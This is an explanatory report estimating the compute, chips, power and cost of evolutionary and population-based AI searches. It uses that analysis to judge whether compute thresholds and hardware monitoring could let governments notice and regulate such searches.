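# Whether the compute cost of evolutionary and population-based AI search makes it visible and governable

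## The argument and the terms it uses

In evolutionary and population-based search, a program builds artificial intelligence (AI) by generating many candidate systems, scoring them, and making new ones from the better ones. More commonly, people decide how a system should learn and then train it. Researchers have used such searches for decades on small problems, such as evolving simulated robots that walk or finding a good layout for a neural network (the type of mathematical function, loosely modelled on the brain, behind most current AI). Some think a large enough search could one day produce general AI, meaning AI about as smart as a person or smarter.

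Such a search would need a great deal of computing power, or "compute". This has led to the argument that the project would use so many chips, so much electricity and so much time that governments would notice it and could regulate it before it succeeded. If the argument is right, this route to advanced AI is one of the easier ones to control, but if it is wrong, regulators who rely on it could miss the searches that matter.

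### Candidates and loops

Suppose an engineer wants a simulated robot to walk. Her program generates 20 neural networks with different random layouts. Each network is a candidate, meaning a system, program or set of weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that a search proposes and scores. The program trains each candidate in the simulator and measures how far the robot walks before falling. It then discards the 15 worst, makes four slightly altered copies of each of the remaining five, and trains and scores the 20 copies. After 50 rounds, it has trained and scored 1,000 candidates, and the engineer keeps the one that made the robot walk farthest.

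The search has two nested loops. The inner loop trains or runs one candidate. The outer loop chooses which candidates to try next. It keeps high scorers and drops low ones, which is called selection. A population-based search keeps many candidates at once and makes new ones from the better ones. Evolutionary search, which passes altered copies from one generation to the next, is the best-known kind.

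The argument rests on multiplying the compute needed to train one candidate by the number of candidates. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. If training one candidate takes 10^15 FLOP, training 1,000 takes 10^18. That total, which includes the discarded candidates, is the search compute. The winning network accounts for a thousandth of it, and an engineer who already knew the right layout could have produced the same walker with 10^15 FLOP.

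Outer loops vary in how much of a system they design. Many engineers use one only to tune a few settings in a system that people otherwise designed, and no one expects that tuning to be visible in satellite images. The argument is about searches in which the outer loop designs most of the system.

### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs, laid out the most ambitious version in *AI-GAs* (2019). An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, learns the architecture, the learning rule and the training environments by itself, and keeps going until it produces general AI. Clune contrasts this with the manual approach, which this report calls the hand-designed pipeline. In that approach, people choose the architecture, the learning rule and the data, and training only sets the weights. He divides the manual approach into two phases. Researchers first discover the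 building blocks of intelligence (he lists dozens, and calls the list very partial), and then somebody has to fit them all together, a job he compares to the Apollo program.

An AI-GA would have three parts, which Clune calls pillars.

The first is learned architectures. An outer loop, rather than a person, chooses how many layers a network has and how they connect. It tries many arrangements and keeps those that learn well. When Clune wrote, an architecture search had already produced the best published results on two standard image-recognition benchmarks.

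The second part is learned learning rules. The outer loop improves how a candidate learns, and it scores each candidate by how quickly it learns new tasks. One family of methods searches for starting weights from which an ordinary, fixed learning rule can learn any task in a set within a few steps. Another trains a network with internal memory, which then learns new tasks through changes in its internal activity while its weights stay fixed. Both take a lot of compute, because scoring a candidate once may require it to learn many tasks from start to finish.

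Clune considers the last part, generated environments, the hardest and least studied. Here the search invents the training problems as well as the systems that solve them. His group's early attempt, an algorithm called POET, did this with obstacle courses for a simulated robot. It starts with one easy course and one agent. Once the agent does well enough, the algorithm copies the course with a small change, such as a wider gap, and copies the agent to practise on it, while the original pair continues in parallel. It tests some or all of the existing agents on each new course and discards the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any. The best performer then starts training on the new course. The algorithm sometimes replaces agents stuck on one course with agents trained on others.

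Searching over all three parts together multiplies the compute needed. A naive search over 100 architectures, 100 learning rules and 100 environments would have to train a million combinations. No sensible search would try them all, but this multiplication is why the amount of compute worries people who like the idea.

Clune insists that an AI-GA is not an "evolutionary approach", even though evolution inspired it. The outer loop could also use gradient-based methods, which compute the direction in which a small change would improve the result, or Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past scores to pick the next trial. A rule that named evolutionary algorithms would therefore be easy to avoid. A gradient-driven outer loop also need not keep a large population, so the argument has to rest on how much compute the search uses, whatever its method.

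Clune expects AI-GAs to need "extraordinary amounts of computation by today's standards". He calls the manual route "more compute-efficient", which he counts as an advantage while compute is scarce. His one proof that the idea can work is biological evolution, which used an amount of computation he describes as unfathomable. Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human equivalent AI* estimates that simulating and testing one artificial creature of human neural complexity would take about 10^17 joules. It then multiplies this by a million, a factor it considers very optimistic, to allow for population sizes, generations, co-evolving species and failed runs. The result is 10^23 joules, roughly what three million one-gigawatt power stations would generate in a year. This estimate assumes a rather literal imitation of evolution, and Clune predicts that researchers will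 find shortcuts that reduce the computation by orders of magnitude, so the figure is better read as a warning about the crudest approach than as a forecast.

Clune's main reason for favoring a search that needs more compute is historical. Computer-vision researchers spent years designing by hand the features that a program should look for in an image, until systems that learned everything from data overtook them from about 2012. He expects the same to happen to the design of AI itself as compute gets cheaper, and he thought it more likely than not that an AI-GA would reach general AI first, though with high uncertainty. He also notes that small teams can start on AI-GAs right away, whereas the manual route eventually needs a huge organization. This is awkward for regulators, because a project with few people gives outsiders little to notice except its hardware.

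### Why regulators care about compute

Hardware is the part of AI development that is easiest to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and identifies four properties that make it the best point for intervention.

Compute is detectable because the biggest AI clusters contain tens of thousands of specialized chips, sit in large industrial buildings and draw dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. It is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Published algorithms are not excludable, because anybody can easily copy them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption method, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

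Compute is also quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs, but they can't measure talent this way. Very few firms make the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for manufacturing advanced chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Nvidia's share of the market for data-center graphics chips, the main chips used for AI, was above 90%, according to sources from 2021 and 2023 that Sastry and colleagues cite. Market shares can change, but such a concentrated supply chain gives governments a few places to apply pressure. Governments would also need to regulate only a small share of chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind.

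A data center that trains 1,000 candidates for an evolutionary search looks the same from outside as one that trains a single chatbot, so finding the building does not reveal whether an outer-loop search is running inside. For that, the owner has to monitor customers' workloads and report them, which reduces customers' privacy.

Lawmakers have turned the idea into compute thresholds, which impose a legal duty above a set number of FLOP or size of computing cluster. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes such thresholds as the most popular way to decide which frontier AI systems a regulation covers, with the caveat that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. A threshold works as a first filter, followed by closer assessment.

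### The four premises

With these pieces in place, the argument comes down to four claims.

1. The search needs far more compute than ordinary training.
2. Outsiders can see that much compute.
3. The search takes long enough for governments to respond before it ends.
4. Rules can reach it.

The argument needs all of these conditions to hold. A compute-intensive search escapes governance if it runs in a hidden building, and even a visible one escapes if it finishes before anyone has decided what to do or runs in a country with no applicable law.

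A brief search of the literature found no author who combines all four claims. Clune expects the search to need a lot of compute, but he doesn't use that point in his section on safety. His concerns there are that an AI-GA is by design a runaway process that might jump ahead suddenly, that its products may have values unlike ours, and that people will struggle to understand them. He calls for more safety research. Later work on open-ended search, which keeps producing novelty without a fixed goal, describes the danger in similar terms. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can constrain such a process without destroying the creativity that makes it useful. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that passing a safety check today may be a poor guide to what the system produces later. This report therefore assembles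 the argument from separate sources, taking the first claim from Clune and most of the rest from the literature on compute governance. No particular author has committed to defending the whole argument, and its claims were not developed to fit together.

Clune's "today" was 2019, and ordinary training runs have grown since then. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months since 2010. At that pace, the largest run of 2024 would use roughly a thousand times as much compute as the largest of 2019. An amount that would have been extraordinary when Clune wrote might now be a normal week's use at a big laboratory. A search stands out only if it uses a lot of compute compared with everything else running at the time, which a large absolute amount does not guarantee.

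A search that is easier to see may also leave less time to stop it. The footprint of a search is the chips, electricity, buildings, money and time that its compute requires. For a given amount of search compute, an operator can use fewer chips for longer or more chips for less time. Since candidates in a population can often train independently, doubling the chips may nearly halve the time. A patient operator can therefore run a small cluster for years, and a rich one can finish quickly in a very large, conspicuous facility. The argument holds only if a search requires so much compute that even the patient operator's cluster is noticeable and even the rich operator's search takes long enough for others to respond. It is possible to calculate whether any realistic search requires that much.

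There are three counterarguments to the claim that the compute footprint is large enough to notice. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so reaching a given level of performance takes less compute each year. A search can also start with a pretrained component, which is an already trained model that proposes, builds or judges the candidates. Sheth and colleagues describe language models serving as general-purpose backbones for open-ended evolution. Distributed training, which trains one model on hardware at several sites joined by ordinary networks, could split a conspicuous cluster into smaller ones that attract no attention.

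How much these objections matter depends on which search one has in mind. Three hypothetical cases span the range.

| Case | What the search does | Search compute |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch case | Uses no pretrained component | 10^30 FLOP |
| Population case | Trains 1,000 candidates with 10^23 FLOP each | 10^26 FLOP |
| Model-driven case | Has a frozen language model, one whose weights no longer change, write 10,000 candidate programs; trains nothing | about 4 x 10^19 FLOP, all of it for writing the programs |

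For comparison, Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 x 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The from-scratch case would take 50,000 times that amount, and the population case would take five times as much. The model-driven case would take 1/500,000 of it, not counting the compute someone else already spent training the language model.

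## Estimating how much compute a search needs

An estimate of search compute multiplies three numbers:

search compute = generations × candidates per generation × FLOP to train and score one candidate

For the walking robot, that is 50 × 20 × 10^15, or 10^18 FLOP. Some searches replace one candidate at a time instead of in generations, so the estimate uses the total number of candidates in place of the first two numbers.

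The compute needed for one candidate is harder to estimate. As a rule of thumb, training a neural network takes about six FLOP per weight for each item of data. Two are used to compute the network's answer and four to calculate how to change the weights. In a language model, the item is a token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Training a network with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Running a trained network takes only two FLOP per weight for each token, so testing this one on a million tokens adds a negligible 2 × 10^15 FLOP.

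Scoring a candidate takes a lot of compute when the search selects for a trait that shows only after a long time. Suppose each candidate runs at 10^15 FLOP per second. If an hour of behavior is enough to judge a candidate, scoring it takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. If a year is needed, for example because the search selects for the ability to learn a profession, scoring takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula multiplies three numbers, but the compute needed for one candidate varies far more than the other two. Architecture searches typically try thousands or tens of thousands of candidates, a tenfold to hundredfold range. A single candidate can take anywhere from 10^15 FLOP, for a small walker, to more than 10^26, for a network as large as the biggest chatbots. A bad guess about the number of candidates might put an analyst's estimate off by a factor of ten, while a bad guess about what the inner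 loop trains can put it off by a factor of a million.

### Making candidates cheaper

The people who run searches know this too, and most of their tricks reduce the cost per candidate.

Early stopping can greatly reduce the compute a search needs. Suppose fully training one candidate takes one unit of compute and the search has 1,000 candidates. Fully training them all would take 1,000 units. With early stopping, the program gives every candidate 1% of full training, continues training the best 100 to 10%, and then finishes training only the best ten of those. The first round uses 10 units and the other two use 9 each, for a total of 28, or about 1/36 as much compute. However, this schedule would probably discard a candidate in the first round if it learned badly at first and very well later, which is the kind of candidate a search for general learning ability should find.

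A search can also let candidates inherit weights. Esteban Real and colleagues did this in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017). When their program altered a network, the altered copy kept its parent's trained weights wherever the layers still matched, so it didn't have to learn everything again. If a copy needs 5% of full training to catch up, inheritance makes it 20 times cheaper. It helps much less when the search is for a learning rule, because the only way to score a learning rule is to watch it teach a network that hasn't yet learned the task. (Later methods go further and share one set of weights among all candidates, which belongs with the discussion of falling compute requirements.)

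Small proxy tasks usually save the most compute. The program trains a miniature version of each candidate on a fraction of the data, and the engineers build only the winner at full size. By the rule of thumb above, a network with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the data takes a hundredth as much compute to train. The method works if the ranking of the miniatures predicts the ranking of the full-size networks, and no one can be sure it does without training some networks at full size.

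Surrogate models, which Clune mentions, can also save compute by predicting a candidate's score from past results so that the program can skip hopeless candidates. He also reports an experiment in which one neural network learned to produce artificial training data for another. The second network learned to recognize handwritten digits four times faster from that data than from real examples. Digit recognition is about the easiest task in the field, so this result is weak evidence about harder problems, but it shows that a search can reduce the compute its own inner loop needs.

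These savings do not simply multiply. If a search trains small models for only 1% of their normal time, the scores may be so noisy that it has to test each candidate several times, which uses up part of the compute it saved.

### What published searches used

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, then at Google, made large-scale architecture search famous with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their outer loop was a neural network that generated designs for other networks. The program trained each candidate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and used its accuracy as the reward for the outer network. The best of 12,800 candidates had an error rate of 3.65%, about the same as the best human designs of the time.

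Real and colleagues followed with an evolutionary version, *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018). The program kept a population of 100 networks. At each step it picked 25 at random, trained an altered copy of the best one, and deleted the oldest network in the population. It tried about 20,000 candidates. The search used small networks and CIFAR-10 images, and this proxy task worked. The resulting design, scaled up, was the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet, a much harder benchmark.

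POET, the obstacle-course algorithm from Clune's group, ran on a very modest budget, because its simulated walkers were tiny.

More recently, in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a rule for reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. Until then, people had written such rules by hand. The researchers trained a population of game-playing agents while an outer loop adjusted the learning rule that all the agents used. The outer loop used gradients, so it was not evolutionary in the usual sense. The rule found using 57 Atari games outperformed every existing rule on those games and also did well on games not used in the search. A larger run used 103 game environments.

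The last column below gives an upper limit on the compute each of these searches used, calculated by multiplying the number of processors by their top speed and the length of the run. Processors rarely sustain their top speed, so the real totals were lower, perhaps by a factor of two to five.

| Search | Hardware and time | Ceiling on search compute |
|---|---|---|
| POET | 256 ordinary processor cores, about 10 days | about 10^19 FLOP |
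| Real and colleagues (2018) | 450 graphics chips, about 7 days | about 10^21 FLOP |
| Zoph and Le | 800 graphics chips, about 28 days | about 8 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Oh and colleagues, larger run | about 2,000 cores of Google's AI chips, about 60 hours | about 3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Each of these totals is large compared with the compute needed to train one of the search's own candidates, but not compared with the biggest training runs of the day. AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program and the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, took about 10^23 FLOP and used a hand-designed pipeline. Zoph and Le's search, regarded at the time as extravagant, used less than a tenth of that. The argument's first premise, that a search needs far more compute than ordinary training, is therefore false for the searches in the table if "ordinary training" means the biggest runs. It might still be true of a search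 for general AI, since these searches had narrow goals.

### The Evolved Transformer mistake

The best-known figure for the cost of an AI search was wrong by a factor of 88, and the reason is a useful warning.

In 2019, David So and colleagues at Google used evolution to improve the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Their search, which produced the Evolved Transformer, combined small proxy models with early stopping. The same year, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, estimated the carbon emissions of several AI projects. It estimated that the Evolved Transformer search emitted about 626,000 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide and compared this with the lifetime emissions of five cars, including fuel. The press repeated the comparison widely.

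*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by David Patterson and colleagues at Google, including the designers of the Evolved Transformer, corrected the emissions figure to 3.2 tons. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search's inner loop trained full-size models, when it trained small ones, and this made their estimate 18.7 times too high. They had also assumed ordinary graphics chips in an average data center rather than Google's own chips in an efficient one, which inflated the estimate by a further factor of just under five.

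Only the factor of 18.7 concerns compute. The other part concerns how much carbon a given amount of compute emits, so it doesn't affect an estimate in FLOP. Strubell and colleagues had the right general method, but they were outsiders working from a published description, and they misjudged how much compute one candidate used. A regulator who hears that a company has searched through 15,000 models is in the same position, and will badly overestimate the compute if they assume each model took as much as a finished product. Patterson and colleagues worked for the company that ran the search, so they had an interest in a low number, but they also had the hardware records.

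### Natural evolution as an upper bound

No published search has produced general AI, so there is no measured compute figure to extrapolate from. Biological evolution is the only process that has produced general intelligence. If someone could estimate how much computation evolution did, that figure might serve as an upper bound, because a search that copied evolution without improving on it should need no more.

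Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2020, as part of her Biological Anchors report. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the report the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how much computation the brains of all animals had done since the first neurons appeared, reasoning as follows.

1. Animals with neurons go back about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
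2. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny. She takes the nematode, a small worm, as her model, and assumes that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment.
3. The best-studied nematode has around 7,500 connections between its neurons. She credits each worm with about 10^4 FLOP per second.
4. All the worms together then do 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP per second, and over 10^16 seconds they do 10^41 FLOP.

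Leaving out larger animals matters less than one might expect. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10^24, almost as much as the worms, but there have been billions of humans for only a moment of evolutionary time. (Astral Codex Ten gives the figure as 10^45. Cotra's own factors multiply to 10^41.)

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) made an earlier estimate by counting neurons. They first asked which parts of evolution an engineer would have to repeat. Computers run on electricity, so she doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry by which cells store energy, although that chemistry may have accounted for much of the evolutionary search. If only nervous systems matter, the relevant history is under a billion years, and the roughly 10^30 bacteria and similar organisms alive today can be excluded.

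There are about 10^19 insects. If each had a fruit fly's brain, with 10^5 neurons, they would have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include all other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 FLOP with a very simple model and 1.2 million with a model that reproduces the cell's electrical behavior. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that, while more abstract models, which treat groups of neurons together, could need only about one FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom also require the computer to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

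They conclude that this would take a machine running at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second. The low end appears to be a mistake, because simulating 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than real time, at one FLOP per neuron per second, takes 10^34 FLOP per second. Multiplying the corrected range by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total of about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, which can be compared with Cotra's estimate. The two estimates are close at the low end, where both use a very simple model of a neuron, but an analyst who thinks that biological detail matters could defend a number ten billion times higher.

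A third approach starts from energy. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, take the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and convert it into FLOP at the rate at which a human brain, or a whole human body, turns energy into computation. Their upper bounds are 6 × 10^40 FLOP with the brain's rate and 2 × 10^40 with the body's. Both are a little below Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weak support for it because converting all the sunlight gives a far higher number. Over 600 million years the Earth receives about 3 × 10^33 joules of sunlight. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, so the total would be more than 10^47 FLOP. The paper's bounds follow only if the calculation includes about one joule in three million. Ahuja and Schmidt present the work as an unpolished draft, and it is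 too weak to refine Cotra's figure.

Cotra also considered a reading of evolution that needs much less compute and fits the compute formula. Evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through brains, and genomes are small. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. Suppose the outer loop needs to run roughly one lifetime of learning for each byte, a useful lifetime lasts about five years, and each candidate runs at 10^16 FLOP per second. One lifetime then takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and 750 million of them take about 10^33. Her median for this case is 3 × 10^33, 30 million times less than the figure from worms.

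She was skeptical that researchers could exploit this. They would have to find an encoding as compact as the genome that still grows into something as large as a brain, and then show that a search can make progress in it. She also pointed out that by the same logic, a learner with the brainpower of a mouse, able to master a new video game within an hour or so, should have cost only a couple of million dollars to produce in 2020, and nobody had one. That kind of evidence goes out of date quickly, but the point about encodings still stands.

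### Reasons the bound may be too high

Shulman and Bostrom list ways in which evolution, which did not have intelligence as a goal, was inefficient as a search for it. Brains use energy and delay maturity, so selection favors less intelligent animals in many environments. Where most creatures die young, the ability to learn has little time to become useful. Much selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and had no mechanism for detecting when it was stuck. A programmer could avoid most of this, for instance by setting a graded series of intelligence tests. Cotra adds that the size of an animal population depends on how many animals the environment can feed, regardless of how many an efficient search would need, and that survival in the wild is a very noisy test of ability.

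Clune predicts shortcuts that would come from working out what role environments played in evolution and imitating only that. He doesn't say how many orders of magnitude of compute this would save. His evidence is that evolution produced intelligence, which shows that such a process can work but not that it can work with much less compute, so his prediction can't be used to calculate how much a search needs.

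Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they give these numbers only to show how little anyone knows. Applied to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36, which is far beyond any computer now in prospect. A saving of 10 leaves 10^31, which a very well-funded project might one day attempt. A saving of 25 leaves 10^16, about ten seconds of work for a single modern AI chip. That is hard to believe, since people have run evolutionary programs on that scale for decades without producing a mind. But no one has an argument that establishes a particular number between 5 and 10.

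Existing AI gives some indirect evidence that a search could need far less compute than evolution used. By Cotra's estimate, evolution performed as much computation as the whole AlphaStar training run in about a hundredth of a second. If intelligence depended only on the amount of computation, AlphaStar should have been no smarter than the first jellyfish. Cotra takes this as a sign that engineers can do vastly better than evolution. That seems right for engineers, but AlphaStar's training pipeline was designed by people who already knew a lot about what worked. We can't assume the same reduction in compute for a search that has to discover those things for itself.

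### Reasons the bound may be too low

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only the animals' brains, but a simulation of evolution would also need to compute the physical world they live in. If each of the 10^21 worms had the equivalent of a 10^11-FLOP-per-second graphics card to simulate its surroundings, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP. That is probably far more than a worm needs. Shulman and Bostrom think a good environment for evolving intelligence would look quite unlike nature and could be far simpler, since AI programs already learn in abstract worlds made of games or mathematical proofs. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the compute needed for the environment but gave up after making little progress. It remains the largest item missing from the bound.

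A more troubling objection is that evolution may have produced intelligence on Earth by luck, in which case its success doesn't show that a search of the same size would succeed again. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had produced them, just as we do, because anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. If Earth was that lucky, 10^41 FLOP would be enough to repeat its computation only once, and that attempt would almost certainly fail.

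How much this worry matters depends on an unsettled philosophical dispute over how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers hold that a person should favor theories on which more observers like herself exist. That view nearly removes the worry, because there would be far more observers if intelligence evolved easily. Others hold that she should only regard herself as a typical member of the observers who actually exist. All of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so she can't infer the difficulty from her own existence and needs other evidence.

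Shulman and Bostrom find two kinds of evidence that avoid this problem. The first is that some abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, at least 560 million years ago, but octopuses independently developed memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from apes. The selection effect guarantees that we find such abilities among our own ancestors, but not that we find them elsewhere, so the steps from simple nervous systems to crow-like intelligence were probably not rare accidents. Still, it might be that no amount of further evolution could turn an octopus brain into a human-level mind.

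The other evidence is when intelligence evolved on Earth. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick several locks, some of which would normally take him days. If we hear about him only when he succeeds, the hard locks will all appear to have taken about the same time, and about that much time will be left at the end. Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years, out of more than five billion in total. By this reasoning, intelligence took only a few very improbable steps to evolve. If there were seven, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The model also implies that at most one of these steps occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

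The timing evidence limits the number of lucky steps, but not how unlikely each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10^20 would fit the timing and would multiply the compute needed for a faithful rerun of evolution by 10^20. This risk to the bound is partly reduced because a search for AI starts with artificial neurons, so it can skip whatever luck went into the origin of life and of complex cells. But if artificial neurons lack some feature that matters, the search may not be able to skip any luck involved in the evolution of the neuron, which all the clever animals inherited from the same ancestor.

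Together, these objections make 10^41 FLOP a poor guide to how much compute a real search would need. Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast, and gave another 10% to the possibility that the requirement was higher still. Her forecast has since turned out too slow, mainly because AI algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. That error doesn't count against the evolution estimate because, according to Astral Codex Ten, her highest and lowest estimates cancel each other out, and removing them hardly changes her result. The evolution bound can show that the most literal copy of evolution is out of reach for the foreseeable future, but estimating the compute for a more efficient search requires specifying that search.

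### The three cases worked out

The from-scratch case is a very ambitious search, too big for anyone to run today but not absurd for the future. Its outer loop runs for 1,000 generations with 1,000 candidates in each. Every candidate gets 10^24 FLOP, which is what a human brain does in its first 32 years if it runs at 10^15 FLOP per second. The total is a million artificial lifetimes, or 10^30 FLOP. That is 11 orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure for evolution and about three below her genome-based figure, so the case already assumes that researchers have found ways to use far less compute. No one knows whether a million lifetimes would be enough.

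In the population case, 1,000 candidates get 10^23 FLOP each. By the rule of thumb, that is enough to train a network with 10 billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens. It is also roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. The whole search uses 10^26 FLOP whether it runs as ten generations of 100 or a single generation of 1,000, but the single generation could finish sooner because all of its candidates can train at once.

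The model-driven case involves no training. A frozen language model that uses 200 billion weights for each token writes 10,000 programs, reading and writing about 10,000 tokens for each one, including its reasoning. At two FLOP per weight per token, each program takes 4 × 10^15 FLOP to write, for a total of 4 × 10^19. This total excludes scoring, which is reasonable if the programs are quick to test. If each one runs for a minute on a processor core that manages 10^11 FLOP per second, scoring adds less than 1%. If each test occupies an AI chip at 10^15 FLOP per second for an hour, scoring requires about 900 times as much compute as writing the programs, which puts the search in a different class.

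The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI development.

| Case | Arithmetic | Search compute | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch | 1,000 generations × 1,000 candidates × 10^24 | 10^30 FLOP | 2,000 times as much |
| Population | 1,000 candidates × 10^23 | 10^26 FLOP | one fifth |
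| Model-driven | 10,000 programs × 4 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | about one twelve-millionth |

Developers seldom publish these numbers, so outsiders estimate them. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels the figure speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The population case falls inside that range. An observer who could measure a data center's total compute to within a factor of two couldn't tell this search from the training of one commercial chatbot.

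The comparison also changes from year to year. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If growth continued at that rate from Grok 4, released in July 2025, a single ordinary training run would reach 10^30 FLOP in 2030, and the from-scratch case would then need no more compute than the largest chatbot. Growth may well slow before that, since each larger run costs more than the last. The population case already no longer stands out from ordinary training. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI's extrapolation puts about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

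Even these ratios overstate the size of searches. Search compute includes every discarded candidate, while the figure for Grok 4 covers one training run and excludes the experiments before it. A laboratory with a hand-designed pipeline also trains many models that it never releases. Comparing a search with all the compute a laboratory uses for research and training in the same period would be fair, and would make the from-scratch case look somewhat smaller and the population case quite ordinary.

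The totals also assume that every candidate trains to the end. If the population case used the early-stopping schedule described above, its 1,000 candidates would use as much compute as 28 full trainings, or 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. Early stopping is harder to use in the from-scratch case, because that search selects for what a candidate can do after a lifetime of learning, and stopping candidates early would select for something else.

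## What the compute looks like from outside: chips, power, money and time

Converting a search's compute into a physical footprint requires assumptions about how fast a chip works, how much electricity it needs, and how long the search may run. The usual reference chip is the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Suppose one H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW) including its share of cooling and other equipment, and runs for 90 days.

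Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip does 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. The population case takes 10^26 FLOP, so it needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days, and they draw 45 megawatts (MW). The from-scratch case takes 10,000 times as much compute, so it needs about 320 million chips and 450 gigawatts (GW). The model-driven case would take one chip about 28 hours.

Observers can also estimate the cost from the number of chips. When Epoch AI estimated what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, it assumed that renting an H100 cost between $1.50 and $3 an hour, with $2 as the going rate. Building a data center costs far more upfront, but the owner keeps it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking AI data centers gives a typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, most of it for chips and servers.

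| Case | Chips | Power | Rent at $2 per chip-hour | Cost of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch | 320 million for 90 days | 450 GW | $1.4 trillion | $13.5 trillion |
| Population | 32,000 for 90 days | 45 MW | $140 million | $1.4 billion |
| Model-driven | 1 for 28 hours | 1.4 kW | $56 | nothing to build |

The rent for the from-scratch case is notional, since nobody has 320 million chips to rent out.

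### How wrong the assumptions could be

The H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and the table assumes that the search achieves 40% of that. This may be optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the H800, a version of the chip with slower memory and connections. But the top speed doubles with less precise 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. The population case would need 87,000 chips at 15% of the 16-bit maximum, or 16,000 at 40% of the 8-bit maximum.

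The power figure of 1.4 kW per H100 is roughly right. The chip alone draws up to 700 watts. Where Epoch AI has no data sheet for a server, it multiplies the chip's power by about 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other building needs. For an H100 this gives 1.5 to 1.7 kW at peak. Epoch AI says data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity, so 1.4 kW lies between the average and the peak.

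Newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their top speed. SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW for its computing equipment, or 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. An actual H100 needs about 1.2 kW on the same basis, without cooling. A population search on the newer chips would therefore need around 30% less power than the table gives.

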